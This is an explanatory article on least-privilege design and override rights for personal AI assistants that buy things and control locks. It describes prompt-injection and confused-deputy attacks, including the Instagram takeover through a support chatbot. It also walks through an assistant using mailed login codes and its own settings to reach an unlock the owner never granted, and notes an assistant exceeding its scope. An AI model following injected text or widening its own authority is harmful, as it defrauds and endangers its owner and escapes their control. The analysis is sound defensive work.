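# Least-privilege design for personal AI assistants with override rights over purchases and access control

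## How an assistant comes to hold its owner's authority

A personal AI assistant is a program that acts for one person, its owner, through that person's own accounts, money and devices. Its core is a language model running in a loop. The owner describes a task in ordinary language, and the model picks a tool, such as a mail search, a web browser or a shop's ordering service, reads the result, and repeats this until the task is complete. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic computing as this loop. Consumer assistants in late 2026 also keep working while the owner is away, and they pay for things, sign in to websites and operate devices in the home.

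An assistant that makes purchases or controls access for its owner needs delegated authority, meaning power the owner has given it to act for them. Computer security usually limits such authority by least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its current task needs. This principle is harder to apply to assistants, especially those with an override, which is authority to set aside or change a control instead of acting within it.

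Meta launched its assistant, Muse, in September 2026. It runs in Meta's cloud on a virtual machine (software that behaves like a separate computer) with its own browser. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it continues long tasks after the owner closes the app and gets back to the owner when something changes or when it needs approval, such as before a purchase. SiliconANGLE noted that this requires access to accounts including mail, calendar, finance, health and smart-home apps.

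OpenAI released always-on assistants called dots on September 29 and opened them to subscribers of the $20-a-month ChatGPT Plus plan on December 2. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a $300 price drop on a television its owner bought a few weeks earlier, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the owner approves. Dots can also order groceries, and US Plus subscribers can authorize purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026).

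Google's Home MCP service, in early access in the US since September 16, lets outside agents such as Claude and OpenClaw read and control the devices connected to Google Home. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. One company's assistant can therefore operate devices in a house through another company's service, and that other company decides which commands go through.

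### Ways of handing over authority

Owners tend to think in terms of permissions. A permission is one allowed operation on one resource, such as ordering from a named shop or locking a named door. But owners usually hand over a credential, meaning a card number, token, key or password that lets its holder use a permission. Most credentials people already have allow far more than the one operation they have in mind, and this mismatch causes a good part of the trouble with assistants.

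The crudest way to give an assistant spending authority is to paste a card number into the chat and tell it to stay within a budget. *Position: AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) argues that the budget then holds only if the model follows the instruction and nobody tricks it. South, Marro and colleagues would rather have the booking service store the card and enforce an explicit spending limit.

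A saved password hardly narrows the assistant's authority, because the assistant signs in as the owner and the site treats it as the owner. With the password to a grocery account, it can order food, and it can usually also change the delivery address, read years of past orders and spend any credit in the account. In a medical example from South and colleagues, a physician's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials that don't specify the agent's limits, so the portal operates as if a physician were present and opens every patient record.

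The newer products hide the password from the model. Meta keeps credentials in secure storage where Muse can use them without seeing them, and OpenAI describes a similar arrangement for dots that sign in through the password manager 1Password. A model that never held a password cannot leak it into an email, but hiding the password does not limit what the assistant can do once it is inside the account.

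The assistant's access can outlast the task. After a login, the website leaves a cookie in the browser, a small file that keeps the session open. The owner of a dot approves the login once, and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the owner clears the cookies, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). This gives the dot a standing permission, which carries over from one task to the next. A login that the owner approved on Monday for a refund may still be open on Thursday, when the dot is doing something else. South and colleagues had already criticised Operator, an earlier OpenAI browser agent, for keeping logins as cookies, which left users little ability to revoke access, control permissions or audit what the agent had done.

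Standing permissions also make an assistant pleasant to use. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026) quotes OpenAI advertising the December version of dots as less likely to ask for permission the owner has already given. But old permissions accumulate, and Microsoft warns in its security guidance for companies that deploy agents that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice.

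Tokens are the alternative to passwords. A token is a string of characters that a service issues to a program so that it need not log in as a person. Many tokens are issued under a standard called OAuth 2.0, which most people have met as the screen for approving an app's access to their calendar. The service can tell that it is dealing with a program, and the owner can cancel the token without changing the password. However, a broad token for a mailbox may let the assistant read, send and delete mail, which is nearly everything the owner can do there. Microsoft describes how companies drift into granting such broad access, and there is no reason to expect households to be more careful. A team gives an agent a broad read-only role because that is quick. When the job grows to include fixing what the agent finds, the team grants wider access than it meant to and moves on.

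A limited token permits only particular operations. Home MCP comes close to this. The owner authorizes the agent through OAuth, and the agent gets five tools, which Mynavi News' *Google「Home MCP」早期提供開始、ClaudeなどAIエージェントからGoogle Homeを操作・分析* (2026) lists: one each for finding the owner's homes, listing the devices in them, reading their current state, operating them and searching their history. Google blocks sensitive operations, such as unlocking a door, and the owner can revoke the agent's access at any time from the Google Home app. These limits restrict dangerous operations but still let the agent read sensitive information. An agent that cannot unlock the door can still search the event history to find out what happened while the owner was out, which would also be useful to a burglar.

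Muse offers similar limits. The owner can let it read mail but not send it, and can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*. Muse can also pay with a single-use card number.

The last method gives the assistant its own identity. South and colleagues propose that the owner register the agent with an identity provider and then issue it a delegation token. A shop that receives the token can verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, whom the agent acts for, and what that person has allowed. Microsoft recommends separate identities for company agents, partly for record-keeping. If several agents share one secret, nobody can tell afterwards which of them acted, and cutting off one cuts off all. Consumer products have barely started on this. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents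 to users* reported in December that OpenAI is working on giving dots their own email addresses. An address would show a plumber that a dot wrote the message, but not what the owner had authorized the dot to agree to. An assistant with its own identity can also still hold far too many permissions.

### Three principles from 1975

The ideas for judging these arrangements are much older than the products. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) sets out eight design principles for protection mechanisms, three of which come up constantly in work on assistants.

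"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" defines least privilege as having every program and every user operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from program errors and user accidents to what those privileges allow. The principle applies even when a program isn't malicious, so it extends readily to an assistant that misreads an email.

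Complete mediation requires checking authority on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because that result becomes outdated when someone's authority changes. A signed-in browser session reuses a result in this way, since the website checks the password once and then accepts any request that arrives with the session cookie.

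Separation of privilege means requiring two keys to open a lock. This is safer than requiring one because different people or programs can hold the keys, so no single mistake or deception will open the lock. Bank safe-deposit boxes work this way. So does a card payment that an assistant can request but only the owner can approve, as long as the assistant can't access what the owner uses to approve it.

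All of this requires an enforcement point, which is ordinary software outside the AI model that checks each action and allows or refuses it. In Muse, a separate component called Sentinel does this. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that training a model to police itself, or instructing it never to spend more than $100, is a weak safeguard because the model's behaviour is probabilistic. A model acting as guard might refuse a forbidden request 99% of the time, and an attacker can look for the 1% of cases where it doesn't.

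Models can also exceed their authority without an attacker. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar of staying within scope ...", according to a company safety executive quoted in CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*.

### Why an assistant is harder to fit than an app

Least privilege works tolerably well for phone apps. The developer of an Android app picks the permissions it needs from a fixed list, and the user sees the list. Because the app does a fixed set of things, an analyst can read its code and check whether, for example, a flashlight app needs access to contacts. An assistant's tasks aren't fixed in this way, because they depend on what its owner asks it to do.

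Christodorescu and colleagues give an example in which a user tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work, that the job is done. The right permissions are easy to write down. The agent may open issue 745 and write in its comment box, but may touch nothing else on the site. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue, so the agent should now read the issue but should not write anything. Somebody or something has to work out these new permissions from a sentence of English. The system can wipe the agent's working memory first, which is safe but throws away what the agent has learned. Or it can revise the permissions while the memory still holds text from the web page, in which case a stranger's text may influence what the agent is allowed to do next.

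The easy response is to grant everything any likely task might need from the start. Commercial pressure also favors this, because Dots and their rivals work best with broad access to the owner's data, apps and accounts, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained* observed. OpenAI does restrict access in one case. When a dot has no assigned task and is doing research in the background, it can read from connected apps but cannot send messages, change content or control the browser. This applies least privilege by mode of work, which is much simpler than applying it by task.

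The second difficulty is prompt injection, in which the assistant follows text in a web page, message or tool result as if it were an instruction from its owner. The model receives the owner's request and the contents of an email as text through the same channel, and it cannot reliably tell which words came from the owner. A sentence at the bottom of a fake invoice, asking the reader to reorder the same goods to a new address, may be enough to make the assistant place the order.

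Much of an assistant's usefulness comes from following instructions it finds while working, so it can't simply ignore them. A tool's documentation is outside text, but the assistant has to follow it to use the tool. If an agent is summarizing an issue that says it depends on another, it should fetch the second issue too. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish such instructions from attacks by where the text came from and how much it changes the task.

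They compare the problem to web pages that load code from elsewhere. Browsers cope because they know the address each script came from and can confine the script. Current agents mostly can't do either. Xcelcor reported that OpenAI says its protections against hidden instructions in web pages reduce the risk but do not remove it.

### A household with five permissions

An invented household makes these problems easier to follow. Its owner has given an assistant permission to do the following:

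1. read the owner's mail;
2. order from a grocery account, which holds some store credit;
3. request card payments, which go ahead only with approval;
4. change its own settings;
5. lock the front door.

The task is to restock the kitchen and to have a plumber let in on Tuesday between 2 and 4 pm.

None of the five permissions looks reckless, and the owner probably granted them at different times for different reasons, but they fit the task poorly. Restocking requires the grocery account, and perhaps a card payment if the credit runs short. To find the plumber's appointment, the assistant needs to read only a handful of messages, not the whole mailbox. Mailbox access also exposes the assistant to text from any stranger who emails the owner. Locking the door is useful once the plumber has left.

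Nothing on the list lets the assistant open the door, and Home MCP would also reject that command. Either the owner comes home or someone grants a further permission, ideally one limited to a single two-hour window. The assistant has authority it doesn't need for this task but can't open the door, which tempts owners to grant it a broad permission.

An order that the store credit covers involves no card payment, so it never reaches the approval step in permission 3. Permission 4 differs in kind from the others because its resource is the assistant itself. This permission is harmless if the settings cover only the language and tone of the assistant's messages. If they include the approval rule for card payments, the assistant can change the control meant to restrain it. The list of five separate permissions then no longer describes the assistant's effective authority, which is everything it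 can bring about, directly or by using one permission to obtain another.

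## What an override is, and when an assistant should have one

An override is authority to set aside or change a control that would otherwise refuse an action or hold it for approval. An assistant has used an override if the enforcement point would have refused or held a particular action under the owner's rules, as they stood before the assistant changed them, and the action went ahead on the assistant's say-so. If those rules would have let the action through, the assistant acted within its permission, however generous that was. The owner or the product's maker must also have granted the authority, even if only by carelessness, so an assistant that gets past a control through a software bug has committed a breach instead.

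An override lets an assistant proceed after a control refuses an action. A broad permission is easy to confuse with an override, but it only widens what the assistant can do before a control refuses. If the owner in the household example recklessly lets the assistant spend up to $2,000 on a grocery order, an order for $1,900 goes through, but an order for $2,100 is still stopped. A standing permission stays open over time. The owner may have opened it for one specific problem and forgotten to lock it down again, as an IT executive describes in IT Brew's *AI agents with access to your bank account and credit card* (2026), but it also gives the assistant no way past a refusal.

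Administrator rights are harder to separate from overrides, because an administrator can usually change the rules. Preuveneers and Joosen (2014), in *Federated Privileged Identity Management for Break-the-Glass*, distinguish the two in hospital software. A doctor may override a refusal to open a patient's record, but only an administrator may modify the access policy. Much of an administrator's work, such as creating an account for a new nurse, overrides nothing. Administrator rights include an override when administrators can change a rule that they themselves must follow. The household assistant's permission to change its own settings can be an override of this kind.

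Engineers also use "human override" for the reverse arrangement, in which a person overrides the machine. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a paper on robots, lists five forms of it: approving every action, approving only risky ones, interrupting, taking over the controls, and reviewing afterwards. An owner can want all five and still give the assistant no override of its own.

### Four kinds of override

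| Kind | Purchase | Lock |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping an approval | Paying a plumber's deposit by card without asking the owner | Opening the door to a courier without the confirmation the lock normally requires |
| Exceeding a limit | Placing a $210 order on an account capped at $150 | Opening the door at 5 pm to a plumber whose access ended at 4 |
| Changing the rule or list | Raising the cap to $300, or adding a shop to the approved list | Adding the plumber to the list of people with a door code |
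| Acting in an emergency | Booking a hotel room, normally off limits, after a fire | Unlocking the door for paramedics |

When an assistant skips an approval or exceeds a limit, the rule stays in place, so the same cap applies to the next order. Changing the rule has a worse effect on later orders. If the assistant raises the cap to $300, a later $280 order looks like any other permitted order, and an owner who checks only for refused or exceptional payments will miss it.

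In SP 800-53, the security control catalogue of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), control AC-3(5) covers information that could disable a system's protections, including access lists and the settings of security services. Organizations that adopt it block access to that information except while the system is out of normal operation, for instance offline for maintenance. Letting an assistant edit its own list of approved shops during a shopping task would go directly against this control.

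Emergency overrides overlap with the other kinds, since paying for a hotel room after a fire means skipping an approval or exceeding a limit. They differ in that the authority exists only during an emergency. Somebody or something therefore has to decide whether there is one, and most disagreements about overrides for assistants concern that decision.

### Audited overrides and breaking the glass

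NIST also has a control for overrides, AC-3(10), which calls for an organization to "employ an audited override of automated access control mechanisms". The organization defines beforehand the conditions for an override and the roles that may use it, uses it only under those conditions, and keeps audit records. NIST's examples of suitable conditions are a threat to human life and an event that threatens the organization's ability to carry out critical work.

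Open Security Architecture's *AC-03 Access Enforcement* reproduces an earlier version of the guidance, which described a "controlled, audited, and manual override of automated mechanisms". The current text omits "manual", but the word shows that the drafters had in mind a person overruling a machine. With an assistant, a program overrules another program. An owner could still define the condition and the role sensibly, for example with "two smoke detectors sounding" as the condition and "the assistant" as the role. "Whenever the assistant thinks it's urgent" doesn't define a condition, because it leaves the assistant to decide when its own limits apply.

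Hospitals have the longest experience with such overrides, which they call break-glass access. *Misuse of ‘Break-the-Glass’ Policies in Hospitals* traces the name to breaking the glass to pull a fire alarm. When a doctor tries to open a record they normally can't access, a warning appears, and the doctor can continue after logging in again and giving a reason. The American Medical Association says that security or compliance staff monitor each access. Preuveneers and Joosen require such access to be temporary, auditable and traceable to an identified user.

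The doctoral thesis *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009) argues that medical care is often too unpredictable for strict access rules, so clinicians must be able to bypass them in a crisis. Preuveneers and Joosen trace the general argument to the computer scientist Povey, who held that there will always be a gap between what an organization needs and what its security mechanisms can express. Povey proposed letting users exceed their permissions if they acknowledged doing so, but only through transactions whose effects the system could roll back. A grocery order can meet that condition because the shop can cancel it, but no system can undo letting a stranger into the house.

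### What the hospital logs contained

In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) examined the access logs of a hospital record system that made extensive use of exceptions, and found them "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions". Auditing the log for misuse was infeasible because it was so large and so many of the stated reasons were preset or uninformative. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* reports figures from Norway, where 12,298 staff, about 45% of the users, opened roughly half of 100,000 patient records by authorizing themselves.

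The most detailed numbers come from the São João hospital in Porto. Portuguese law lets only a fixed group of specialists see patients' genetic reports, but hospital staff outside the group could open them freely until May 2009, when the hospital added a break-glass warning. In *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues counted what happened from then until the end of 2012. People outside the group tried to open reports 5,608 times. In 45% of these cases, they gave up when they saw the warning. In the other 3,071, they overrode it, while the authorized specialists opened reports only 567 times. Overrides made up 84% of the accesses that went through, the same share that people outside the group had accounted for before the warning existed.

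The reasons staff gave aren't much use to an auditor. In 40% of the overrides, staff picked the preset answer that they urgently needed the report. One user picked it 134 times, and another claimed 131 times that they belonged, or should belong, to the authorized group. Among those who typed their own reason, about half wrote that they were the patient's doctor and had ordered the test. If that was true, the hospital was making doctors use an override to read results they had asked for. Ferreira and colleagues suspected this and suggested reviewing who was in the group.

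Hospitals use automated medicine cabinets that release a drug after a pharmacist has checked the order. An override lets staff skip that check in urgent cases, much as an assistant might be allowed to skip its owner's approval. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on these cabinets, reports that overrides are often used in non-urgent cases, and mentions queues at the cabinet as one reason nurses turn to workarounds.

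Review after the fact has often been weak too. In 2014 Norway's national auditor, Riksrevisjonen, examined four hospital trusts. It reported in *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler* that the record systems accepted any word or character as a reason, and that none of the trusts systematically checked its logs on its own initiative. At one trust, one employee's use of special access opened the patient's record to other staff for 24 hours.

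Prompt follow-up seems to prevent repeat unauthorized access. In a nonrandomized trial, *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, a warning email after an employee's first unauthorized access was 95% effective in preventing a repeat.

The first lesson for an assistant is to count how often it uses an override. If the owner expected to need the override once a year and the assistant uses it every other week, the ordinary permission is probably badly set. If the grocery order keeps exceeding $150 because food prices have risen, the owner should raise the cap and keep the override for unexpected cases. Rostad and Edsberg similarly used the informative reasons in their log as a starting point for working out what access staff should have had without an exception.

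The deterrents will probably work less well on an assistant. The Porto warning and the email act on people, who may worry about their jobs or feel embarrassed. A language model can write a plausible reason for every override without effort, and a page of fluent reasons may be harder to audit than a column of one-word entries like "urgent". But an owner has far fewer entries to read than a hospital, and can look into every one if the assistant overrides a control only four times a year.

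### The argument for emergency overrides

The case for giving an assistant an emergency override rests on three premises:

1. Some emergencies cannot wait for the owner.
2. Nobody can write rules in advance that cover them all.
3. The assistant can tell a real emergency from a false or staged one.

If all three are true, an assistant without an override will sometimes fail to prevent avoidable harm. The hospital literature supports the first two, at least for hospitals. It provides much less support for the third, because break-glass systems leave that judgement to a clinician, who can often examine the patient and is accountable for the decision. An assistant usually has to rely on messages and device readings alone.

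If a smoke alarm sounds at 3 am and the owner sleeps through it, the assistant could unlock the front door for the fire crew. This emergency can't wait, but it is also the most predictable one in the house, so the owner can write a rule for it when the detector is installed. The model's judgement adds little, because it depends on the same detector as the rule. It could even do harm, if a false email about an alarm test led the model to keep the door locked. False alarms matter too, because steam from a shower could set off the detector and leave the door unlocked while the owner sleeps.

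A message about a locked-out relative is harder. At 11 pm in January, a text arrives from an unknown number saying that the owner's cousin has lost his phone and is standing outside in the cold. The owner doesn't answer. Either the cousin or a burglar could have written exactly this message. A more capable model doesn't solve the problem, because the text would be the same either way. The assistant needs evidence from somewhere else, such as the doorbell camera or a call to the cousin's wife on a number the owner saved earlier. But then it is following a checking procedure that the owner could have written in advance. Waiting is also less risky than it first appears, because the cousin can usually go to a neighbour, and the assistant can call an ambulance if he is in danger from the cold.

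The third case is a bill that falls due while the owner is on an eleven-hour flight. The payment can't wait until the plane lands, but the owner knew about the flight and probably about the bill, and could have approved the payment before boarding. A surprise bill is a reason for suspicion, since a fake invoice with new bank details and a same-day deadline is a common fraud. The harm from not paying is often just a late fee. It can be worse, as when an insurance policy lapses at midnight, but a narrow permission to pay that insurer up to the usual premium covers this without an override.

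Some arithmetic shows how much the third premise demands. Let *p* be the probability that an apparent emergency is real, *L* the loss the override prevents if it is, and *D* the damage it does if it isn't. The override is worth using only when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*D*.

If paying a bill would avoid a $40 late fee but risks sending $1,200 to a fraudster, the assistant has to be about 97% sure the bill is legitimate before paying. In a possible fire, failing to act may lead to a death, so a much lower probability that the fire is real is enough to justify an override.

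High probabilities are hard to reach when real emergencies are rare. Suppose an assistant reads 10,000 messages a year and one of them reports a real emergency that can't wait. If the model correctly flags that one, but also flags one ordinary message in a thousand, it will use its override about ten times by mistake and once correctly. That puts *p* at about one in eleven, so the loss prevented has to be more than ten times the damage. Attackers make this worse, because they can keep rewording a message until the model classifies it as an emergency.

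### Narrower substitutes

An owner can get much of the benefit of an emergency override while granting less authority. One way is to have a sensor trigger a fixed action without relying on the model's judgement. For example, if two detectors in different rooms sound and the owner doesn't respond within a minute, ordinary software unlocks the front door and rings the owner's phone. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes a similar approach for health records when the patient cannot consent. Its framework evaluates emergency requests on verified evidence of the emergency and releases only the smallest relevant set of records. Someone can still fool a sensor, but they need access to the device and can't do it by sending an email.

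Another way is to name a second person who can approve when the owner can't, such as a sister or a neighbour. This is Saltzer and Schroeder's two-key principle, with a spare holder for one of the keys. A sister can handle surprises better than a sensor can, because she can think about a situation nobody planned for and may recognize the cousin's voice. In *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), a design for AI agents that manage computing infrastructure, only a human operator can sign an emergency override. Separate software verifies the signature, and the agents never have access to the credentials. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* likewise gives the emergency option on its patient card to the clinician who responds to the emergency. The weakness is that the sister may be asleep too, or the same message may fool her.

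The assistant can also have an override that expires quickly and alerts the owner. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) argues against keeping powerful emergency accounts permanently ready, and cites a breach at Microsoft in which an attacker used an account with that kind of elevated access. It proposes an emergency account that can only request temporary access, needs approval from several people and immediately alerts the security team. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) would send emergency actions through the same checkpoint as ordinary ones, but with a narrower scope, a short time limit and a mandatory review afterwards. It also acknowledges that revoking authority cannot undo a completed action, which is the main limit of this approach. For example, an assistant with a five-minute override could let a burglar in before an owner on a plane sees the alert.

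Defenders of broader overrides reply that the substitutes fail in the same cases that made overrides necessary. Suppose the owner is under anaesthetic and a neighbour writes that water is coming through the ceiling. Nobody fitted a leak sensor, the owner's sister isn't answering, and an emergency plumber wants a $400 deposit and someone to open the door. No rule covers this, and Povey argues that some such case will always turn up, however many rules the owner writes.

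This is a fair objection to sensors, and to a second approver who can't be reached. But it makes the argument depend entirely on the third premise. In a case nobody foresaw, the assistant has no prepared check and must rely on its own reading of a message, and a burglar can invent an unforeseen emergency as easily as a foreseeable one. Without an override, the assistant can still keep ringing the sister, contact the hospital ward, or ask the neighbour to find the building's caretaker, though in a bad case the owner loses a ceiling that an override would have saved.

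Povey's rollback condition is a reasonable way to divide the remaining cases. An assistant could have a small emergency spending override, say $400 once a month, for bookings it can cancel or payments the owner can dispute. The most the owner could then lose is an amount they chose beforehand. The harm from opening a door because of a message can't be capped this way, so that decision should stay with a sensor rule or a person.

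The case for letting an assistant change the rule or the list itself is the weakest. The plumber in the flood needs to be paid once and let in once, and the assistant cannot do either faster by changing the owner's spending cap or adding a name to the door list. Those changes would also outlast the emergency, and the assistant could use them to gain more permissions.

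## How broad overrides create escalation paths

An assistant can sometimes use one permission to gain another that its owner never granted. Someone who can read a mailbox can often reset the passwords of accounts registered to that address, and someone who can edit an access list can add a name to it. An escalation path is a chain of such steps, each allowed on its own, that ends in an action the owner did not authorize. Overrides shorten these chains by removing a control that might have stopped one of the steps.

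### Calculating effective authority

To work out an assistant's effective authority, the owner lists the permissions they granted, then adds any others that each one would let the assistant obtain. The added permissions may lead to more, so the owner repeats this step until a full pass adds nothing.

In symbols, let *G* be the set of granted permissions, and let *A* → *b* mean that whoever holds all the permissions in *A* can obtain *b*. Then

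*E*₀ = *G*

*E*ₖ₊₁ = *E*ₖ ∪ {*b* : some rule *A* → *b* has *A* ⊆ *E*ₖ}

and effective authority is the set at which *E*ₖ₊₁ = *E*ₖ. With a finite list of possible permissions the calculation always ends, since every pass except the last adds at least one.

Doing this for the household from earlier requires a few more details. Suppose the lock maker emails a one-time login code to the owner whenever someone tries to sign in. Its website lets the account holder edit the list of people who may open the door, and anyone on the list can unlock it remotely. Suppose also that the assistant's settings include the approval rule for card payments. The owner granted the assistant five permissions: reading mail, ordering groceries, requesting card payments, changing its own settings and locking the door.

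| Pass | The assistant uses | It obtains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mail, which contains login codes | Access to the lock maker's account |
| 1 | Its own settings | Card payments without approval |
| 2 | The lock maker's account | Editing the entry list |
| 3 | The entry list | Unlocking the front door |
| 4 | Everything so far | Nothing new |

The number of permissions has grown from five to nine. Google's Home MCP would still reject an unlock command, but the assistant bypasses it by accessing the lock through the lock maker's website.

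To fix this, the mail service hides security codes, sign-in links and password-reset messages from the assistant, and the owner removes the assistant's access to its own settings. The assistant is left with four permissions, which it can't use to gain any others. It can still do the shopping and find the plumber's appointment, but the owner now has to type in a code when it needs to sign in somewhere.

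Either change alone restricts the assistant less than both together. If the owner removes only the settings permission, the assistant can still reach seven permissions, including unlocking the door. If the mail service hides the codes but the assistant keeps its settings permission, it can reach six, assuming the code filter isn't one of the settings it controls. If it is, the assistant can switch the filter off and regain the ability to unlock the door.

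### What theory says about the general question

Long before AI assistants existed, computer scientists were asking whether someone could eventually gain a given permission. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) represents a system as a table, with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and the permitted operations in the cells. Commands can change the table if it already contains certain permissions. For example, a command might let a file's owner give someone else the right to read the file.

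Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether a permission could ever appear in a cell that didn't have it. Their proof constructs a table whose commands imitate the steps of an arbitrary computer program, so that the permission appears if and only if the program halts. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

The imitation works only if the table can grow without limit. If the commands cannot create new users or resources, the question is decidable, though the computation may be very slow. A house with one lock, one mailbox and a few accounts is therefore an easy case. An assistant that can open new accounts, start other agents and write their permissions brings the household closer to the undecidable case.

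The take-grant model, which Jones, Lipton and Snyder introduced in 1976, represents users, programs and resources as points in a diagram and permissions as arrows between them. If Alice has "take" permission over Bob, she can acquire any permission he holds, and if she has "grant" permission over him, she can give him any permission she holds. Because the model restricts how permissions spread, an algorithm can decide, in time proportional to the size of the diagram, whether Alice could ever obtain a given permission. Access to a mailbox that receives login codes works much like "take" permission over every account that sends them.

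The usual take-grant answer assumes that everyone along the path cooperates. That assumption suits automated services well, even if it sounds too pessimistic for a household. The lock maker's server, for example, will send a login code at any hour to whoever requests one and let in whoever enters it.

The rules are hard to know in practice because no company publishes a list of everything its permissions lead to, and a missing rule makes the calculated authority too small. *Not a-Muse-d!*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times on Meta's assistant, Muse, gives an example. Muse reminded a Meta employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that she said she had never let it access. A colleague replied that Muse had default permission to read push notifications on Android phones. Reuters reproduced the access with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute. Meta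 called the reported problems isolated incidents and said that Muse can access other apps only through permissions people explicitly grant.

Anyone who can read notifications can read messages from any app that shows them there. On many phones, that includes texted login codes. An owner who hid emailed codes but overlooked notifications could still have left the lock account open.

### Measured authority in coding agents

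Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, did something close to this calculation for three coding agents (Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI). They listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder or reading a file of credentials. For each outcome in each of 13 configurations, they worked out the smallest group of participants (the agent, the user or an AI reviewer) that could bring it about. Nobody seems to have done this calculation for a consumer shopping assistant.

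OpenCode's Plan mode blocks the agent's ordinary file-editing tool but leaves the command line open, and the agent can edit files from there. Chen and colleagues found that the agent could bring about the same 537 outcomes without anyone's help in Plan mode as in the unrestricted Build mode. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the command line, which cuts the reachable outcomes from 552 in its other modes to 76.

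In Codex, by contrast, Full Access mode barely widened what the system as a whole could do, reaching 599 outcomes against 597 in the modes with approval. But it raised the share of reachable outcomes that the agent could bring about alone from 53% to 100%. Switching off card approval in the household has the same effect, because the assistant could already make card payments with the owner's approval and can now make them alone.

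These results concern programming tools and show what is possible, not how often it happens. They are still good evidence that a mode's name doesn't reliably indicate what the mode prevents. The household's door is like OpenCode's files in that one route is blocked and another is left open.

### The confused deputy

Some escalation paths exist because a program uses its authority for the wrong person. Norm Hardy named this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a compiler on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the operator's billing records were in the same directory. Users could choose the file where the compiler saved debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. That user had no permission to change the file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing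 records.

The compiler acted for two parties and had no way to distinguish whose authority it was using when it wrote the file. Hardy's remedy was to require the user to supply the authority to write to a file along with the file's name, so that the compiler wouldn't need to use its own authority.

An assistant is more vulnerable than the compiler because it takes requests in ordinary language, and anyone who can email the owner can write one. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) defines a confused deputy as an AI agent that injected content manipulates into using its legitimate authority for an attacker's goal. Because the agent has permission for the action, a check limited to whether the assistant may order groceries will let a fraudulent grocery order through.

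In May 2026, attackers took over prominent Instagram accounts by persuading Meta's customer-support chatbot to change the accounts' contact details, according to The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot*. The chatbot had authority over those accounts that the attackers lacked. Meta disabled the functions involved the same evening. The chatbot was a company's assistant, but a personal assistant that can change the recovery address on its owner's accounts creates the same escalation path.

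Limiting the deputy's authority limits the damage it can do. Dantuluri and Sundi, whose company sells software for controlling agents, built a broker that checks each action outside the model, and compared it with the common practice of passing one broad credential to every helper agent. In 2,000 simulated cases, a compromised helper with the broad credential could reach all 8,100 actions in the environment. With the broker, it could reach 1.5 on average, exactly those in its assigned task. The first result is expected, since the broad credential covers every action. The more useful finding is that the limited agent's reach does not grow with the environment. An owner who connects a tenth account to a broadly authorized assistant exposes that account too, even if the current task has nothing to do with it.

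A hijacked agent can still misuse the permissions it was given for its task. If it is allowed to order groceries, an attacker can make it order the wrong ones.

### Control over one's own permissions

Most rules in the household calculation yield one new permission each, but an assistant that can change its own settings gains every permission those settings can grant. That is only one permission if the settings page controls just the approval rule. If the page can also connect new accounts, the owner has to add all of those accounts to the calculation, along with any further permissions the assistant could reach through them.

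A broad override also weakens the owner's other precautions. A spending cap, a list of approved shops and a filter for login codes give little protection if the assistant can edit them.

Escalation doesn't require a hostile assistant. Suppose the owner gets tired of confirming milk purchases and writes, "stop asking me about groceries." The assistant turns off a setting called "ask before card payments," which stops the grocery messages but also removes approval for every other card payment. The owner may not notice for weeks, because nothing looks different until a payment goes wrong.

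Emergency overrides also add rules that involve people outside the household. If the assistant may unlock the door whenever a message convinces it that someone is in danger, anyone who can write a convincing message can get it to unlock the door. The owner should therefore consider what a stranger with an email account can reach through the assistant.

### Dangerous combinations

Permissions can also be harmless separately but dangerous together, even when neither one unlocks the other. For example, reading bank balances and posting in a group chat are both ordinary tasks for an assistant, but an assistant that can do both can post the balances in the chat.

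Meta proposed a simple test for such combinations in October 2025, under the name "Agents Rule of Two". Within a single session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- it processes input that someone untrustworthy may have written;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

If a task needs all three at once, a person or some other reliable check has to approve what the agent does. Because nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, Meta's rule assumes that an attack gets through and removes something the attack needs. To steal data, an attacker has to get text in front of the agent, have the agent reach the data, and have it send the data out. Blocking any of these steps stops the theft.

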